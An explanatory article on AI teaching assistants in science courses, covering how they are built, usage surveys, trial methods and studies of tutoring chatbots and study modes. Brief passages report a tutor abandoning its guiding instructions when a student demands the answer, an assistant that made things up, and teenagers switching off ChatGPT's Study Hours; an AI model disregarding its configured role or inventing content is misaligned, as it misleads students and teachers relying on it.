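# AI Teaching Assistants in Science Education: What They Can Do, What Trials Show and Who Checks Them

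## What an AI teaching assistant is and how its effect is measured

An AI teaching assistant is a language model set up to help students or teachers with coursework. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program trained on a very large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. An assistant that helps a student through conversation is called an AI tutor. Universities and companies build some of these systems for a single course or school subject, but students also use general chatbots that weren't set up for teaching.

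In science courses, AI teaching assistants explain ideas, give hints on problems, comment on worked solutions and answer questions about the course itself, such as what the exam covers. The chatbots studied in *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (Neagu, Wong and colleagues, 2026) include StemChat, which is part of a self-study platform for university science and engineering students and is instructed to guide them with questions and hints. Teachers also use assistants, mostly to prepare material. *A review on the use of large language models as virtual tutors* (García-Méndez, de Arriba-Pérez and Somoza-López, 2024) found 29 educational systems in research up to early 2023, and their most common tasks were answering queries and writing questions. One of the more unusual systems summarised the chats of secondary school pupils playing a game about ecosystems and identified signs of confusion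 and frustration.

### How a course assistant is built

Most developers start from a general model that somebody else trained. They add standing instructions, which the model receives before each conversation and the student usually never sees. In *Small Language Models for Curriculum-based Guidance* (2025), these instructions began with "You are a friendly and supportive teaching assistant", named the course and the institution, and told the model to answer questions about course administration too. The developers also included the words "Don't solve this for me" in the prompts. Such instructions influence a model's answers, but the model may not always follow them. The developers set a low standard for their design, though their models were small. They kept improving it until at least half of the models could answer more than half of the questions in a way that fitted the instructions,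 the conversation and the course materials.

A general model also lacks information specific to the course, such as what the lecturer said in week four or which sign convention the course uses. There are two common ways to add this information, and *ARIA* (2026), a paper on an assistant for a university course in statics and mechanics of materials, discusses both. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on material from the subject. Retrieval leaves the model unchanged, fetches passages from the course materials and gives them to the model before it answers. ARIA uses retrieval, as do the other course assistants described here. With retrieval, a lecturer who corrects a slide only has to replace the file, whereas a fine-tuned model would need more training.

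Some assistants also receive an expert's solution. The model can then compare the student's work with an answer that a person has already checked, which is easier than solving the problem and judging the work at the same time. García-Méndez and colleagues describe a 2022 grading system that took in a reference answer along with the student's.

Suppose a first-year physics student types, "Why isn't the acceleration zero at the top of the throw, if the ball has stopped?" Before the term began, the lecturer uploaded slides, notes and a textbook chapter. Software cut them into short passages and turned each into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, calculated so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The software now computes an embedding for the student's question and looks for the passages with the closest embeddings. It might find a slide on free fall and half a page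 on the difference between velocity and acceleration. It sends these to the model with the standing instructions, the conversation so far and the question. The model writes a reply, perhaps asking which forces act on the ball at the top, and the student sees it with a link to the slide.

*Reducing Barriers to Academic Support* (2026) and *An AI Teaching Assistant for Motion Picture Engineering* (2026) both describe roughly this sequence. Other designs vary it. The assistant in *BLADE* (2026) is designed to point students to a textbook excerpt or the right minute of a lecture recording rather than state the answer. *Teaching Astronomy with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an assistant with a coordinating program that chooses between the lecturer's own materials and a reference textbook, and can search again. All these developers hope that links will lead students to check what they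 read. A link makes checking easier, but it only shows where a passage came from. The reply may still misstate the passage, or the search may have fetched the wrong one.

### What came before language models

Computer tutors are decades older than chatbots. In a typical rule-based intelligent tutoring system, experts wrote down the correct steps for solving problems in a narrow topic, along with common student mistakes. The program compared each step the student entered with those rules, marked it at once, and offered hints that the experts had written in advance, the last of which often gave the step itself. Many systems also kept a running estimate of which skills the student had mastered and used it to choose the next problem. Such systems could produce learning gains in controlled settings, as Neagu and colleagues note, although some students learned to click through the hints or guess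 systematically until the answer appeared. The systems took a lot of work to build because experts had to write new rules for each topic. Students could also respond only in the forms that the program recognised.

Language models removed most of that work. A student can now ask about nearly any topic in ordinary words, and nobody has to anticipate the question. But nobody has checked the reply, whereas an expert had approved every hint in the older systems. General models also tend to answer directly because their training rewards helpfulness. This conflicts with scaffolding, the practice of fitting help to what the student can already do and withdrawing it as the student improves.

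### How many students use AI

The broadest figures come from PISA, the test of 15-year-olds run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. More than 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies took part in 2025. The results, published in September 2026, show that 46% of students in OECD countries used AI chatbots at least weekly to help them learn. Students also answered separate questions about using chatbots for particular schoolwork tasks. On these questions, *Students are using AI in school and test scores are down* (Hong, 2026) reports that 86% had used a chatbot for at least one of the tasks, and the OECD's *Student school life and beyond* reports that about one in five used chatbots almost daily.

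Figures for American teenagers are lower, perhaps because the questions differed. McClain, Anderson and colleagues surveyed 1,458 people aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025 for *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026). They found that 54% had used chatbots for help with schoolwork, but only 10% did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help.

University students' use of generative AI is close to universal, at least in Britain. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) reports a December 2025 poll of 1,054 full-time undergraduates. In that poll, 94% had used generative AI to help with assessed work, up from 89% a year earlier and just over half the year before that. The most common use was to have a concept explained, at 61%, and 12% had put AI-written text straight into an assignment. In the United States, 57% of undergraduates use AI every week, according to a Gallup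 and Lumina Foundation figure cited in *Impacts of AI in Higher Education* (Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon, 2026).

All of these numbers are self-reported and cover every subject, not only science. Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon found that students reported far more misuse of AI by their peers than by themselves, which is a reason to treat self-reports with caution. If the respondents were typical students, the two estimates cannot both be right.

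### Solving, explaining and causing someone to learn

People who say that an AI system is good at physics may mean that it solves physics problems. That is the easiest claim to test, because researchers can compare the model's answers with a key without involving students. Explaining a solution is a different skill. A model can reach the right number and justify it badly, or explain a principle well and then make an arithmetic mistake, so someone who knows the subject has to judge the explanation.

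Neither test shows whether students have learned anything. A student can follow a clear explanation of Ohm's law, agree with every line, and still be unable to choose the right equation an hour later, so researchers have to test students to detect learning. *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom*, a review by Microsoft researchers Kathleen Walker and Mihaela Vorvoreanu, points out that many early studies measured motivation and engagement instead of skill. Students' own sense of progress is a poor substitute for testing. The review cites experiments in programming, not science, where students who had worked with a language model rated their skills higher than their graded work justified.

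A test can mislead if students can use the AI while taking it, because it then measures assisted performance (what a student can do with the AI's help) rather than unassisted performance (what the same student can do once the AI is gone). Better homework done with AI is likewise evidence only of assisted performance. AI can improve one and worsen the other. In a school mathematics study that Microsoft's review cites, students with AI completed more practice exercises but scored 17% lower on a later test than students who had never had it. Assisted performance may be what matters for someone whose job will always include the tool. A course that aims for students to retain knowledge needs to measure unassisted performance, preferably after some weeks and with problems that differ from the ones practised.

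### How trials measure an effect

PISA is a supervised test, so it measures what students can do on their own, but it can't show how AI affects their abilities. Students who used AI for specific tasks, such as summarising texts or drafting, scored about 20 points lower in science than students who did not, a gap the OECD equates to around a year of schooling. The OECD reports only an association, and warns that the pattern may reflect who takes up AI and how they use it. Struggling students may turn to chatbots more often. Hong's article nevertheless opens by saying that AI has led to a drop in scores. Students who used AI weekly for learning in general did about as well as non-users, which fits poorly with the idea that AI lowers scores whatever the use. Scores had also been falling since 2003, long before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

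A randomised trial avoids the problem of who chooses to use AI by randomly assigning students either to get the assistant or to join a control group. With enough students, the two groups will start out much alike in ability, motivation and everything else, including things nobody thought to measure, so any later difference beyond what chance would produce must come from what the researchers gave them. The result depends heavily on what the control group does instead. An assistant may look impressive compared with no help at all but ordinary compared with a good worksheet or a human tutor.

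Take an invented example. Two classes sit the same test. The control class averages 60 points and the class with the AI averages 64. Whether four points is a lot depends on how widely students differ, and the usual measure of that is the standard deviation (SD), roughly the typical distance of a score from the average. If the SD is 12, the effect size is

(64 − 60) / 12 = 0.33.

Researchers would call this an effect of 0.33 SD. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average student in the AI class did better than about 63% of the control class, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Dividing by the SD lets researchers compare trials that used different tests and pool them in a meta-analysis. It can also make an effect look larger when the students are very similar. In a group with an SD of 8, the same four points would give an effect of 0.5 SD.

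A four-point difference could also be due to chance. A confidence interval gives the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well; if researchers repeated a study many times, 95% of the 95% intervals they calculated would contain the true value. If researchers randomly assigned individual students to two groups of 30, the interval would run from about −2 to 10 points, so the assistant might have done slight harm or a great deal of good. With 300 students in each group, it would narrow to roughly 2 to 6 points. Because that range excludes zero, researchers would call the result statistically significant, which means that chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference. A statistically significant effect can still be small. When researchers randomly assign whole classes instead of individual students, they need many classes, because students who share a teacher tend to have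 similar results, and two classes are too few whatever their size.

Even in a randomised trial, attrition, the loss of participants before the final test, can make an AI assistant look effective when it isn't. For example, 30 students whose assistant taught them nothing might average 60 if they all took the test. If the six weakest, who would have averaged 44, miss it, the other 24 average 64. Careful researchers therefore report how many students left each group and whether they differed from those who stayed.

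Other students stay but never open the assistant. The standard method, called intention to treat, is to analyse all students in the groups they were randomly assigned to, whatever they did afterwards. If researchers compared only the users with the control group, the users might be the keener students, and the comparison would then have the same flaw as the PISA figures. Intention to treat measures the effect of offering the assistant, which can be much smaller than the effect of using it. If half of the class use it and gain eight points each, while the rest ignore it and gain nothing, the class average rises by four. For a school deciding whether to buy a system, the effect of the offer is usually more useful to know, since a school can give students access but has much less control over whether they use it.

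## Breaking a scientific task into steps a student can use

Task decomposition means dividing a task into smaller steps, each with its own goal. A chemistry student finding an acid's concentration by titration might write a balanced equation, work out how much base they added, convert that into an amount of acid and divide by the acid's volume. Teachers have long split problems this way, as did the experts who wrote the rules for older tutoring systems. A language model can now list the steps for almost any problem in a few seconds, but a student won't necessarily learn anything from the list.

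### Splitting a problem to solve it, or to teach it

Developers often have a language model split a problem into steps just to make a correct answer more likely. The best-known method is chain-of-thought prompting, where the model writes out intermediate steps before answering. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) surveyed such methods in *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* and sorted them by who decides the steps. People can fix all the steps in advance, the model can choose them for each question, or people can write an outline and let the model fill in the details. Fixed steps are predictable but can't adapt to an unusual question. A model that chooses the steps can adapt, but it may leave out a necessary step or add an irrelevant one. When each step builds on the one before, an early mistake carries through to the end.

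These methods succeed if the final answer is right, even if a beginner couldn't follow the steps or one step is ten times harder than the next. When a task is split up for teaching, the student has to be able to do each step and eventually learn to split up the next problem without help. A model that solves mechanics problems well can usually list the steps it took, but that list is a worked solution, and a student who reads it hasn't yet solved any of the problem themselves.

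Tufino and Gregorcic (2025), in *Creating a customisable freely-accessible Socratic AI physics tutor*, found that a standard version of Google's Gemini also tended to solve a physics problem straight away. When they gave Gemini a detailed script describing a tutor's role, it led the student through the problem with questions instead.

### What to check in a list of steps

A teacher checking a model's list of steps can start with their order. Each step should use only information from the question or an earlier step. In the titration, the student can't convert an amount of base into an amount of acid before knowing the ratio in which the two react.

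Missing steps are harder to spot, particularly for an expert, who may do them without noticing. For example, "Put the numbers into the energy equation" leaves out an earlier step, deciding whether energy is conserved.

The student also has to be able to attempt each step. *EduFair-Bench (2026)*, a test of whether AI tutors treat different groups of students fairly, counts a step as scaffolded if the tutor poses a concrete sub-question and doesn't answer it in the same message. In its chemistry example, the tutor asks what kind of reaction an acid and a base undergo, waits for the answer, and then asks for the two products. Whether students can answer depends on what they already know, so steps that suit one student may be too hard for another.

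Finally, the student should make whichever decision the problem is meant to teach. EduFair-Bench's definition of scaffolding doesn't guarantee this. In its mathematics example, a tutor asks for 50/60, gets an answer, and then tells the student to multiply by 12. The student does both calculations, but the tutor chooses them. The benchmark therefore records separately whether a tutor has given away part of the solution, and one message can count as both scaffolded and a giveaway.

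Dividing a problem into smaller steps makes each step easier to attempt, but it also takes away decisions the student would otherwise make. Telling the student what a step is for partly remedies this. *Sherpa (2026)*, a paper on teaching language models to adapt their tutoring, distinguishes a student who wants to see one step done from a student who no longer follows how the steps fit together. The second student asks for "the roadmap, not just the next operation", meaning the current subgoal and how it leads to the final one, which a flat list of operations wouldn't do much to explain.

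### A lump of clay and two charged balls

A problem from a training system for the German Physics Olympiad, a competition for secondary school students, shows how much can depend on one step. Two identical small balls with equal electric charge rest on a horizontal surface. The right-hand ball is fixed in place, and the left-hand ball is free to move and starts far away. A lump of clay hits the left-hand ball and sticks to it, and the two slide without friction towards the right-hand ball, which repels them. Students have to work out how close the clay and left-hand ball get to the right-hand ball.

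The original uses symbols, but numbers make the steps easier to follow. Suppose each ball has a mass of 20 g and a charge of 0.5 µC (microcoulombs), and the clay has a mass of 10 g and arrives at 3 m/s. The collision conserves momentum, which is mass times velocity, so the speed v of the ball and clay together follows from

0.010 × 3 = (0.010 + 0.020) × v, which gives v = 1 m/s.

Their kinetic energy, the energy of motion, is then

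½ × 0.030 × 1² = 0.015 J.

As they approach the other ball, this energy turns into electrical potential energy. For two equal charges q at a distance r, that energy is kq²/r, where k is about 9.0 × 10⁹ in standard units. The ball and clay stop when all the kinetic energy has gone, at

r = 9.0 × 10⁹ × (0.5 × 10⁻⁶)² / 0.015 = 0.15 m, or 15 cm.

Suppose a model or a student skips the momentum step and uses conservation of energy throughout. The clay's initial kinetic energy is ½ × 0.010 × 3² = 0.045 J. Setting this equal to the potential energy gives a closest distance of 5 cm. This is a third of the correct distance, because two thirds of the kinetic energy went into deforming and warming the clay when it hit. The answer is wrong even though the arithmetic is correct, the steps are in a sensible order and a student could do each one.

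A student who follows the correct split can learn that the problem has two parts, divided at the moment the clay sticks to the ball, and that kinetic energy is conserved only in the second. The faulty split teaches the student to use energy conservation whenever something moves. That habit works in many textbook problems, so the student may keep it for a long time. Checking momentum reveals the mistake. If kinetic energy were conserved in the collision, the ball and clay would leave at about 1.7 m/s with a momentum of 0.052 kg m/s, but the clay brought in only 0.030 kg m/s.

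A third version reaches 15 cm but teaches rather little. If the tutor begins with "Use conservation of momentum to find the speed after the collision", the student only has to put numbers into a formula. If the tutor instead asks what the collision conserves and why, the student has to work out the physics. A weaker student may need a smaller question first, such as what happens to the shape of the clay, but can still decide what is conserved.

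### Feedback built on an expert's list

*Developing an LLM-Based Feedback System Grounded in Evidence-Centered Design* (Maus, Kieser and colleagues, 2025) describes the training system that includes this problem. The researchers who built it decided how to split up the task themselves rather than leaving that to the model. For each of six problems, they wrote an evidentiary scheme, a list of what a good solution should show, arranged by type of knowledge. The scheme for the clay problem contained roughly the following.

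| Type of knowledge | What a good solution shows |
|---|---|
| Concepts | The collision conserves momentum but not kinetic energy; afterwards kinetic energy becomes potential energy, and none is left at the closest point |
| Assumptions | The balls are small enough to treat as points, and start far enough apart to ignore their initial potential energy |
| Procedure | The problem has two parts: momentum gives the speed after the collision, then energy gives the distance |
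| Facts | The formulas for momentum, kinetic energy and the potential energy of two charges |
| Mathematics | Correct algebra from the speed of the clay to the closest distance |

A student who used energy conservation throughout might get the formulas and most of the algebra right and still miss the first and third rows. The scheme shows where the mistake is, whereas ordinary marking would record only a wrong answer. The researchers left out planning and self-monitoring, which they consider part of problem solving but which are hard to see in a written solution.

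The prompt sent to the model, an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, had five parts: general instructions to act as a helpful tutor, the problem, the student's solution, the evidentiary scheme and rules for the feedback. The rules required the model to check the solution against the scheme and correct it where necessary, in no more than 100 words, without revealing the full solution unless the student had nearly reached it. The student revised the solution after the first round of feedback and then received a second and final round. Both rounds together cost about 0.7 US cents.

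One of the rules required the model to provide the main idea or the next step, which is hard to reconcile with leaving the key decision to the student. If a student has applied energy conservation to the whole clay problem, the main idea is that the collision conserves momentum but not kinetic energy. Once the feedback states this, the student has only the algebra left to do.

The researchers invited everyone who had registered for the Olympiad, and 38 students tried at least one problem and rated the feedback. They gave 64 ratings, more than half for the first problem. On a five-point scale, they rated the feedback an average of 3.6 for usefulness and 4.4 for correctness. Two people with physics training then checked the feedback and found errors in 13 of the 64 cases, or 20%. Some were calculation mistakes, but others involved wrong concepts, unsuitable strategies or a correct approach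 marked as wrong.

Students rarely noticed errors in the feedback, and only two mentioned them in their written comments. On the first problem, the nine students who received faulty feedback rated its correctness at 4.0 on average, against 4.3 among the 27 who received correct feedback. Groups this small could have missed a real difference, but the students were volunteers from a physics competition, whom one would expect to be better than most at spotting mistakes.

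The most common complaint was that the feedback didn't fit the student's own solution. One student who had placed the axes differently from the expert got feedback that a correct idea "wasn't quite right". Maus and colleagues acknowledge that their schemes push students towards a single route. They suggest adding more routes to each scheme, or first checking whether the student has taken the expected one. A newer model would probably make fewer errors than GPT-4o and might recognise more alternative solutions. The study didn't test whether the feedback improved anyone's problem solving, which ratings can't measure.

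### Comments on each line, and hints one at a time

Another option is to let students choose their own steps and to comment only on what they write. *aiPlato* (Dange, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) studied a homework platform of the same name in an introductory mechanics course at the University of Texas at Arlington. Students type or handwrite a solution, and the software separates it into lines. When they press "Evaluate My Work", they get comments on particular lines and partial credit for sound reasoning. In one example, a student working out the gravitational force inside a planet had used the surface area of a sphere instead of its volume. The software pointed to the two affected lines and gave a hint, but not the corrected formula.

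Students could also ask for the next step, a hint, a chat with an AI tutor or the whole solution, but they mostly didn't. On the first problem of the last assignment, all 61 students who attempted it used the evaluation button, 152 times in total, while nine asked for the next step, 33 times in total. This looks like students doing their own thinking, as the researchers concluded, but students who opened the full solution kept only 10% of the credit, so the figures don't show what they would have done without that penalty.

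The paper's main result is that students who attempted more of the optional aiPlato problems scored higher on the final exam. Of the 87 students, the 16 who attempted the most averaged 85.4, and the 39 who attempted the fewest averaged 71.5. The 13.86-point gap is about 0.81 SD, which would be a very large effect for four homework assignments. The paper describes the gap as adjusted for earlier results, but it is exactly the difference between the two unadjusted averages. A separate analysis that did adjust for earlier exam, quiz and homework scores still found a statistically significant association.

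Students chose whether to use aiPlato, however, rather than being assigned at random. Those who volunteer for extra homework are likely to be more motivated, and they also get more practice, which could raise their scores even without AI. Dange and colleagues say their study can't establish cause. Two of the four authors are affiliated with the company that makes the platform. The study does show fairly convincingly that a few dozen students will revise their work repeatedly when they can get comments on each line.

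A student can use a chain of hints without having written any of a solution. The model reveals a little at a time until the student can answer. Jangra and Muresan (2025), in *Designing and Evaluating Chain-of-Hints for Scientific Question Answering*, compared two versions. For static hints, the model wrote four hints in advance from the question and its answer. For dynamic hints, it also took account of the student's wrong attempts. One participant, asked which kingdom *Candida* and *Trichophyton* belong to, first answered "worms". The hint drew attention to the word "kingdom". After the participant guessed "bacteria", another hint connected the organisms with athlete's foot and thrush, and the participant answered "fungus".

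The researchers gave 30 short questions from biology, chemistry, physics and geology to 41 adults, most of whom had a degree. Participants correctly answered an average of 6.36 questions out of ten without hints, 7.61 with static hints and 7.88 with dynamic hints. Dynamic hints worked somewhat better straight after a mistake, with 31% leading directly to a correct answer, compared with 24% of static hints. But participants said slightly more often that dynamic hints gave the answer away (18% against 15%).

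Participants could see the hints while answering, so these scores measure assisted performance. The ten questions without hints always came first, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the quiz. A hint can also help someone answer correctly without teaching any science, like the one that told participants the name they were looking for began with the letter A. Questions with one-word answers have few steps to divide, so such hints narrow down the possible answers, whereas a hint in the clay problem can point to a decision.

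Developers also can't easily screen out bad hints by computer. Jangra and Muresan compared participants' judgements with two automatic checks for hints that gave the answer away. Word matching caught about 8% of the hints participants reported, and another language model caught 18%. For now, somebody has to read the hints or ask students about them.

### The same steps with and without a chatbot

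A chatbot may not add much if an expert has already split a problem well. Hahn, Falkenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this at the University of Göttingen in *AI-generated support, worked examples, and script-based learning in undergraduate physics*. They wrote a solution to a problem on Gauss's law, which relates the electric field through a closed surface to the charge inside it. They divided the solution into subgoals, each with a short explanation, and added questions for students to answer in their own words. One group read this as a PDF, another received the same steps from a chatbot that discussed their answers and responded to questions, and a third worked from the ordinary lecture script.

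Nine existing class groups, 86 students in all, were randomly assigned to the three conditions. On a test scored from 0 to 1, average scores rose from 0.58 to 0.74 with the chatbot, from 0.66 to 0.72 with the PDF, and from 0.59 to 0.67 with the script. The chatbot group gained the most, but the differences in gains were not statistically significant. Four weeks later, 57 students took the test again, and the PDF group averaged 0.81, the chatbot group 0.72, and the script group 0.65. Only the difference between the PDF and script groups was statistically significant, and the students who came back may not have been typical of their groups.

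Nine class groups are too few for a firm conclusion, and the researchers analysed the students as individuals, which can make the results look too certain. The chatbot ran on Qwen3-30B, a fairly small model, and a stronger one might have explained the physics better. Still, the results give no good reason to think that a step-by-step solution works because of the conversation.

Students also seemed to prefer the PDF. For a later homework assignment on a related law, 46 of them could choose between a PDF and a chatbot version. In each of the original groups, between 62% and 71% used only the PDF, and at most 8% used only the chatbot. This may be partly because students can scroll up in a PDF to return to earlier steps.

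### When the student helps to make the plan

All of these designs give the student some help with the steps, but students also need to learn to split a problem themselves. Most research on teaching this skill directly is in computing. Smith (2025), in *Assessing Problem Decomposition in CS1 for the GenAI Era*, notes that introductory courses often leave it out and that teachers don't agree on how to teach or test it. *Planning on Paper* (2026) describes the difficulties beginners have when they draw diagrams to break up programming tasks, and recommends assessing decomposition separately from writing the program. A physics teacher could similarly give marks for a plan before students calculate anything.

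Some tutors do begin by asking for a plan. Hashmi and Rebello (2025), in *Analyzing Undergraduate Problem-Solving in Physics Through Interaction With an AI Chatbot*, had 150 first-year students work out whether a human cannonball, launched by a spring, would clear a wall. The chatbot opened with a question such as "What is your approach?" and then led the student through five or six smaller problems. One copy of GPT-4o asked the questions while a second checked the answers. At the start, only 10–15% of students asked about a specific idea or calculation, and the others said things like "I don't know how to start". By the fourth turn, about 58% asked something specific. (The paper gives both 100% and 75% for the last turn.)

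The chatbot had by then divided the problem for the students, and it is easier to ask a specific question about the energy in a spring when the tutor has just mentioned it. The developers had also fixed the order of the questions, so students could follow their own approaches only to a limited extent. The students may still have been learning to locate their own difficulties, but the study did not test them afterwards and had no comparison group.

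Programming tools let students keep more control. *A Plan-Tracing Interface for AI-Supported Algorithm Planning (2026)* describes one in which students write a plan in ordinary language, work through it by hand on a sample input and get comments from an AI before they write any code. DBox helps students develop their own way of dividing a programming problem and gives gradually stronger hints. According to the summary in *MazeMate (2025)*, students solved problems significantly better with DBox than with an AI helper that had no such structure, and felt more confident and more responsible for the result.

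Science problems don't have sample inputs in quite the same sense, but a student can often test a plan on an extreme case. Suppose the ball in the clay problem is so heavy that the clay hardly moves it. Nearly all the kinetic energy is then lost in the collision, as it is when clay hits a wall, so a plan that assumes the collision conserves kinetic energy must be wrong. A model could prompt the student to try that case without naming the missing step.

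The model could also supply all the steps and leave the student to organise them. In *From Passive Consumption to Active Interaction*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) worked with eight computer science doctoral students studying mathematical proofs. In one condition, the learner had to scratch off a covering with the mouse to read the model's hints and explanations. Quiz scores averaged 80% with the covering and 77.5% without it, a difference of a quarter of a question on a ten-question quiz, which is far too small to draw conclusions from. The participants' suggestions may be more useful. One was to shuffle the steps and have the learner put them in order. In the clay problem, a teacher could add a false step about conserving kinetic energy and ask students to remove it.

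### Laboratory work and open questions

A laboratory or research project may have no expert solution to compare the student's steps with. A student who wants to measure how a star's brightness changes has to decide which star to observe, when, for how long and with which other stars to compare it. The right choices depend on the telescope, the site and the weather, and several plans could be good. A tutor can still ask whether the student has a reason for each decision.

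Tuveri and Riggio (2026), in *Generative AI in Higher Education Laboratory Learning*, describe AstroTutor, a version of ChatGPT set up for a master's course in astrophysics at the University of Cagliari. One student pasted in an observing plan that already had dates, exposure times and comparison stars. AstroTutor kept the plan and pointed out reasons that were weak or missing. For example, the plan needed to connect atmospheric blurring with the size of the area in which the student would measure the star's light. It also needed a way to check afterwards that the comparison stars had stayed constant in brightness.

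Several reasons of this kind appeared in the group's final report, though they might have come from the lecturer or other students. The study covers only five chat logs from three students, and the researchers did not set out to measure learning. One student reported that AstroTutor had made things up, and it sometimes gave verdicts that resembled grades, which its designers had not intended. The study is a good example of what a model can do with a student's plan, but it provides almost no evidence of how often a model does this well.

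The model can also take over unnoticed more easily in open tasks, because no answer key marks where help ends. *A pedagogically guided LLM framework for scaffolding human-AI cocreation (2026)*, a paper about creative group projects, proposes that teachers specify before each activity which work students must do themselves. It distinguishes a model that does the creative work from one that chooses the group's focus, criteria or next step. The second could easily happen in a science project, where students might take every measurement themselves but let the model decide what to measure. The proposal has not been tested, but a teacher could adopt it with little effort.

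The largest trial of AI help in a physical biology laboratory comes from research on AI risk. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help beginners learn laboratory skills that could be misused. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked on five tasks. They knew the goal of each task but received no procedure or help from staff. The researchers randomly assigned them access to either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models of the time.

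The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with access to the models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without access (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small. The differences on individual tasks were not statistically significant either, although the success rate was higher with the models on four of the five.

The trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the models, because far fewer people finished than the researchers had expected (about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group). The true completion rate with the models might plausibly have been anywhere from a quarter of the rate without them to 2.6 times that rate. When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, they found that a larger share of the model group than of the internet group had completed the step in 21 cases. The models may have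 helped people to start and to get further, even if they didn't help many to finish.

The trial is only indirect evidence about teaching. It measured what people could do while they had the models and did not test the same people without them. Nobody had set the models up as tutors, and students in a teaching laboratory normally have a written procedure and an instructor who can show them what to do. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that beginners may learn some manual steps better by watching than by reading. The models also sometimes gave wrong technical details, which are hard for people new to a laboratory to spot.

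The result is even weaker evidence about later models. Newer ones have replaced nearly all the models the participants used, and people have had more practice with them. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their figures as an estimate for future systems or for models with specialised tools. To find out whether current models help students learn laboratory work, researchers would have to give both groups an instructor, choose tasks that more beginners can finish, and then have every student carry out a procedure without AI.

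## Guiding instead of telling, and whether students go along

A chatbot that can divide a problem into sensible steps will often write them all out at once, followed by the answer. Developers who want it to act as a tutor have to make it withhold some of this. Even then, a guiding question does little for a student who ignores it.

### Why chatbots tend to give the answer

Developers usually turn a newly trained language model into a chatbot by having people compare pairs of replies, then adjusting the model to write more like the preferred ones. Most people who ask a question want an answer, so the people comparing replies tend to prefer direct, complete ones, but a tutor sometimes has to withhold the answer a student asks for.

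The training text probably adds to the problem. It contains many textbook explanations and worked solutions, but Hardy and Kim (2026) point out in *Knowledge without Wisdom* that it includes almost no real talk from primary school classrooms. Examples of a teacher waiting while a pupil looks for a mistake are rare.

### Training a model to tutor

The easiest remedy is to write better standing instructions. OpenAI did this for ChatGPT's study mode with help from teachers, scientists and education specialists, according to Campus Technology's *New ChatGPT Study Mode Guides Students Through Questions* (2025). Developers can also include a few sample exchanges for the model to imitate. However, what the student types can override the instructions. Neagu and colleagues show a conversation from StemChat, the chatbot for science and engineering students, in which the tutor keeps guiding the student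 but gives the answer when the student demands it.

Fine-tuning a model on conversations in which a tutor guides a student well has a more lasting effect. One collection, MathDial, has 2,262 conversations about school mathematics between human tutors and a language model playing the student. Such conversations are expensive to produce, and a model trained on school arithmetic might not guide students as well in a subject such as organic chemistry.

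The third method uses the preferences of people who know good teaching. They see a conversation with two possible next replies and mark the better one. A second program, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices, and developers use its scores to adjust the tutor. Much the same procedure made the chatbot so ready to answer, but with different raters and a different idea of a good reply. Google used this method for LearnLM, the education model that, according to The Decoder's *Guided Learning in Gemini uses questions and explanations to deepen understanding*, powers the tutoring mode in its Gemini chatbot. A reward model can learn raters' preferences fairly well. One built for MathTutorBench, a mathematics tutoring benchmark, distinguished expert teachers' replies from novices' 84% of the time. But its scores don't show whether students learn more from the replies that experts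 prefer.

### Study modes in late 2026

ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all offer a mode that guides students with questions, and in most cases students can leave it whenever they like.

OpenAI's *Using study mode in ChatGPT* tells users to turn the mode on by typing "@study" and choosing it from the menu, and to turn it off by deleting the label. When OpenAI launched study mode in 2025, it presented easy switching during a conversation as an advantage. The help page warns that study mode sometimes gives direct answers. Universities with certain ChatGPT Edu accounts can make study mode compulsory for ordinary conversations, and their students don't see the off control. The requirement doesn't cover customised chatbots or project folders, so students could presumably still get direct answers there.

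In August 2026, OpenAI added more features for 13- to 17-year-olds. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes reminders that steer students towards study mode when they seem to be taking a shortcut with homework, and Study Hours, which are times that a parent or teenager can set for new conversations to start in study mode. Testers from Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, found both easy to avoid. They report in the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* that teenagers could leave Study Hours by deleting "@study" and could skip the tutoring with a "Show me the answer" option. Fowler (2026), who works at the institute, reports in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that this option appeared 43% of the time during Study Hours set by a parent.

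OpenAI disputes the assessment. It told Marketplace (*ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds*, 2026) that most of the testing may have finished before parental controls were fully active. That objection mainly concerns alerts to parents. Study Hours were almost certainly working, because the testers deleted a label that ChatGPT adds during those hours. On its help page, OpenAI tells users to delete the label to turn the mode off. Some parents may not realise that Study Hours only set a default, which students can change.

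Google's version is called Guided Learning. *Guided Learning in Gemini* (Heymans, 2025) gives a physics homework example in which ordinary Gemini supplied its information at once, while Guided Learning began by breaking the problem into steps. Users of the Gemini app select the mode themselves (Google, *Use learning tools in Gemini Apps*), so a student who prefers an answer can use the normal chat. On 3 November 2026 Google announced that it was adding Guided Learning to Google Classroom worldwide and testing it in Search at selected US schools (Rojas, 2026, *Google rolls out Guided Learning AI tool to schools worldwide*). *Google will switch off Gemini for school students unless schools opt in* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company will also turn off Gemini and Search for school students' accounts until schools switch them on. This lets schools control access but doesn't determine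 whether students with access accept guidance.

Anthropic opened Claude's learning mode to all users in August 2025. Users choose "Learning" from a menu of styles and can turn it off at any time, according to Engadget's *Anthropic brings Claude's learning mode to regular users and devs*.

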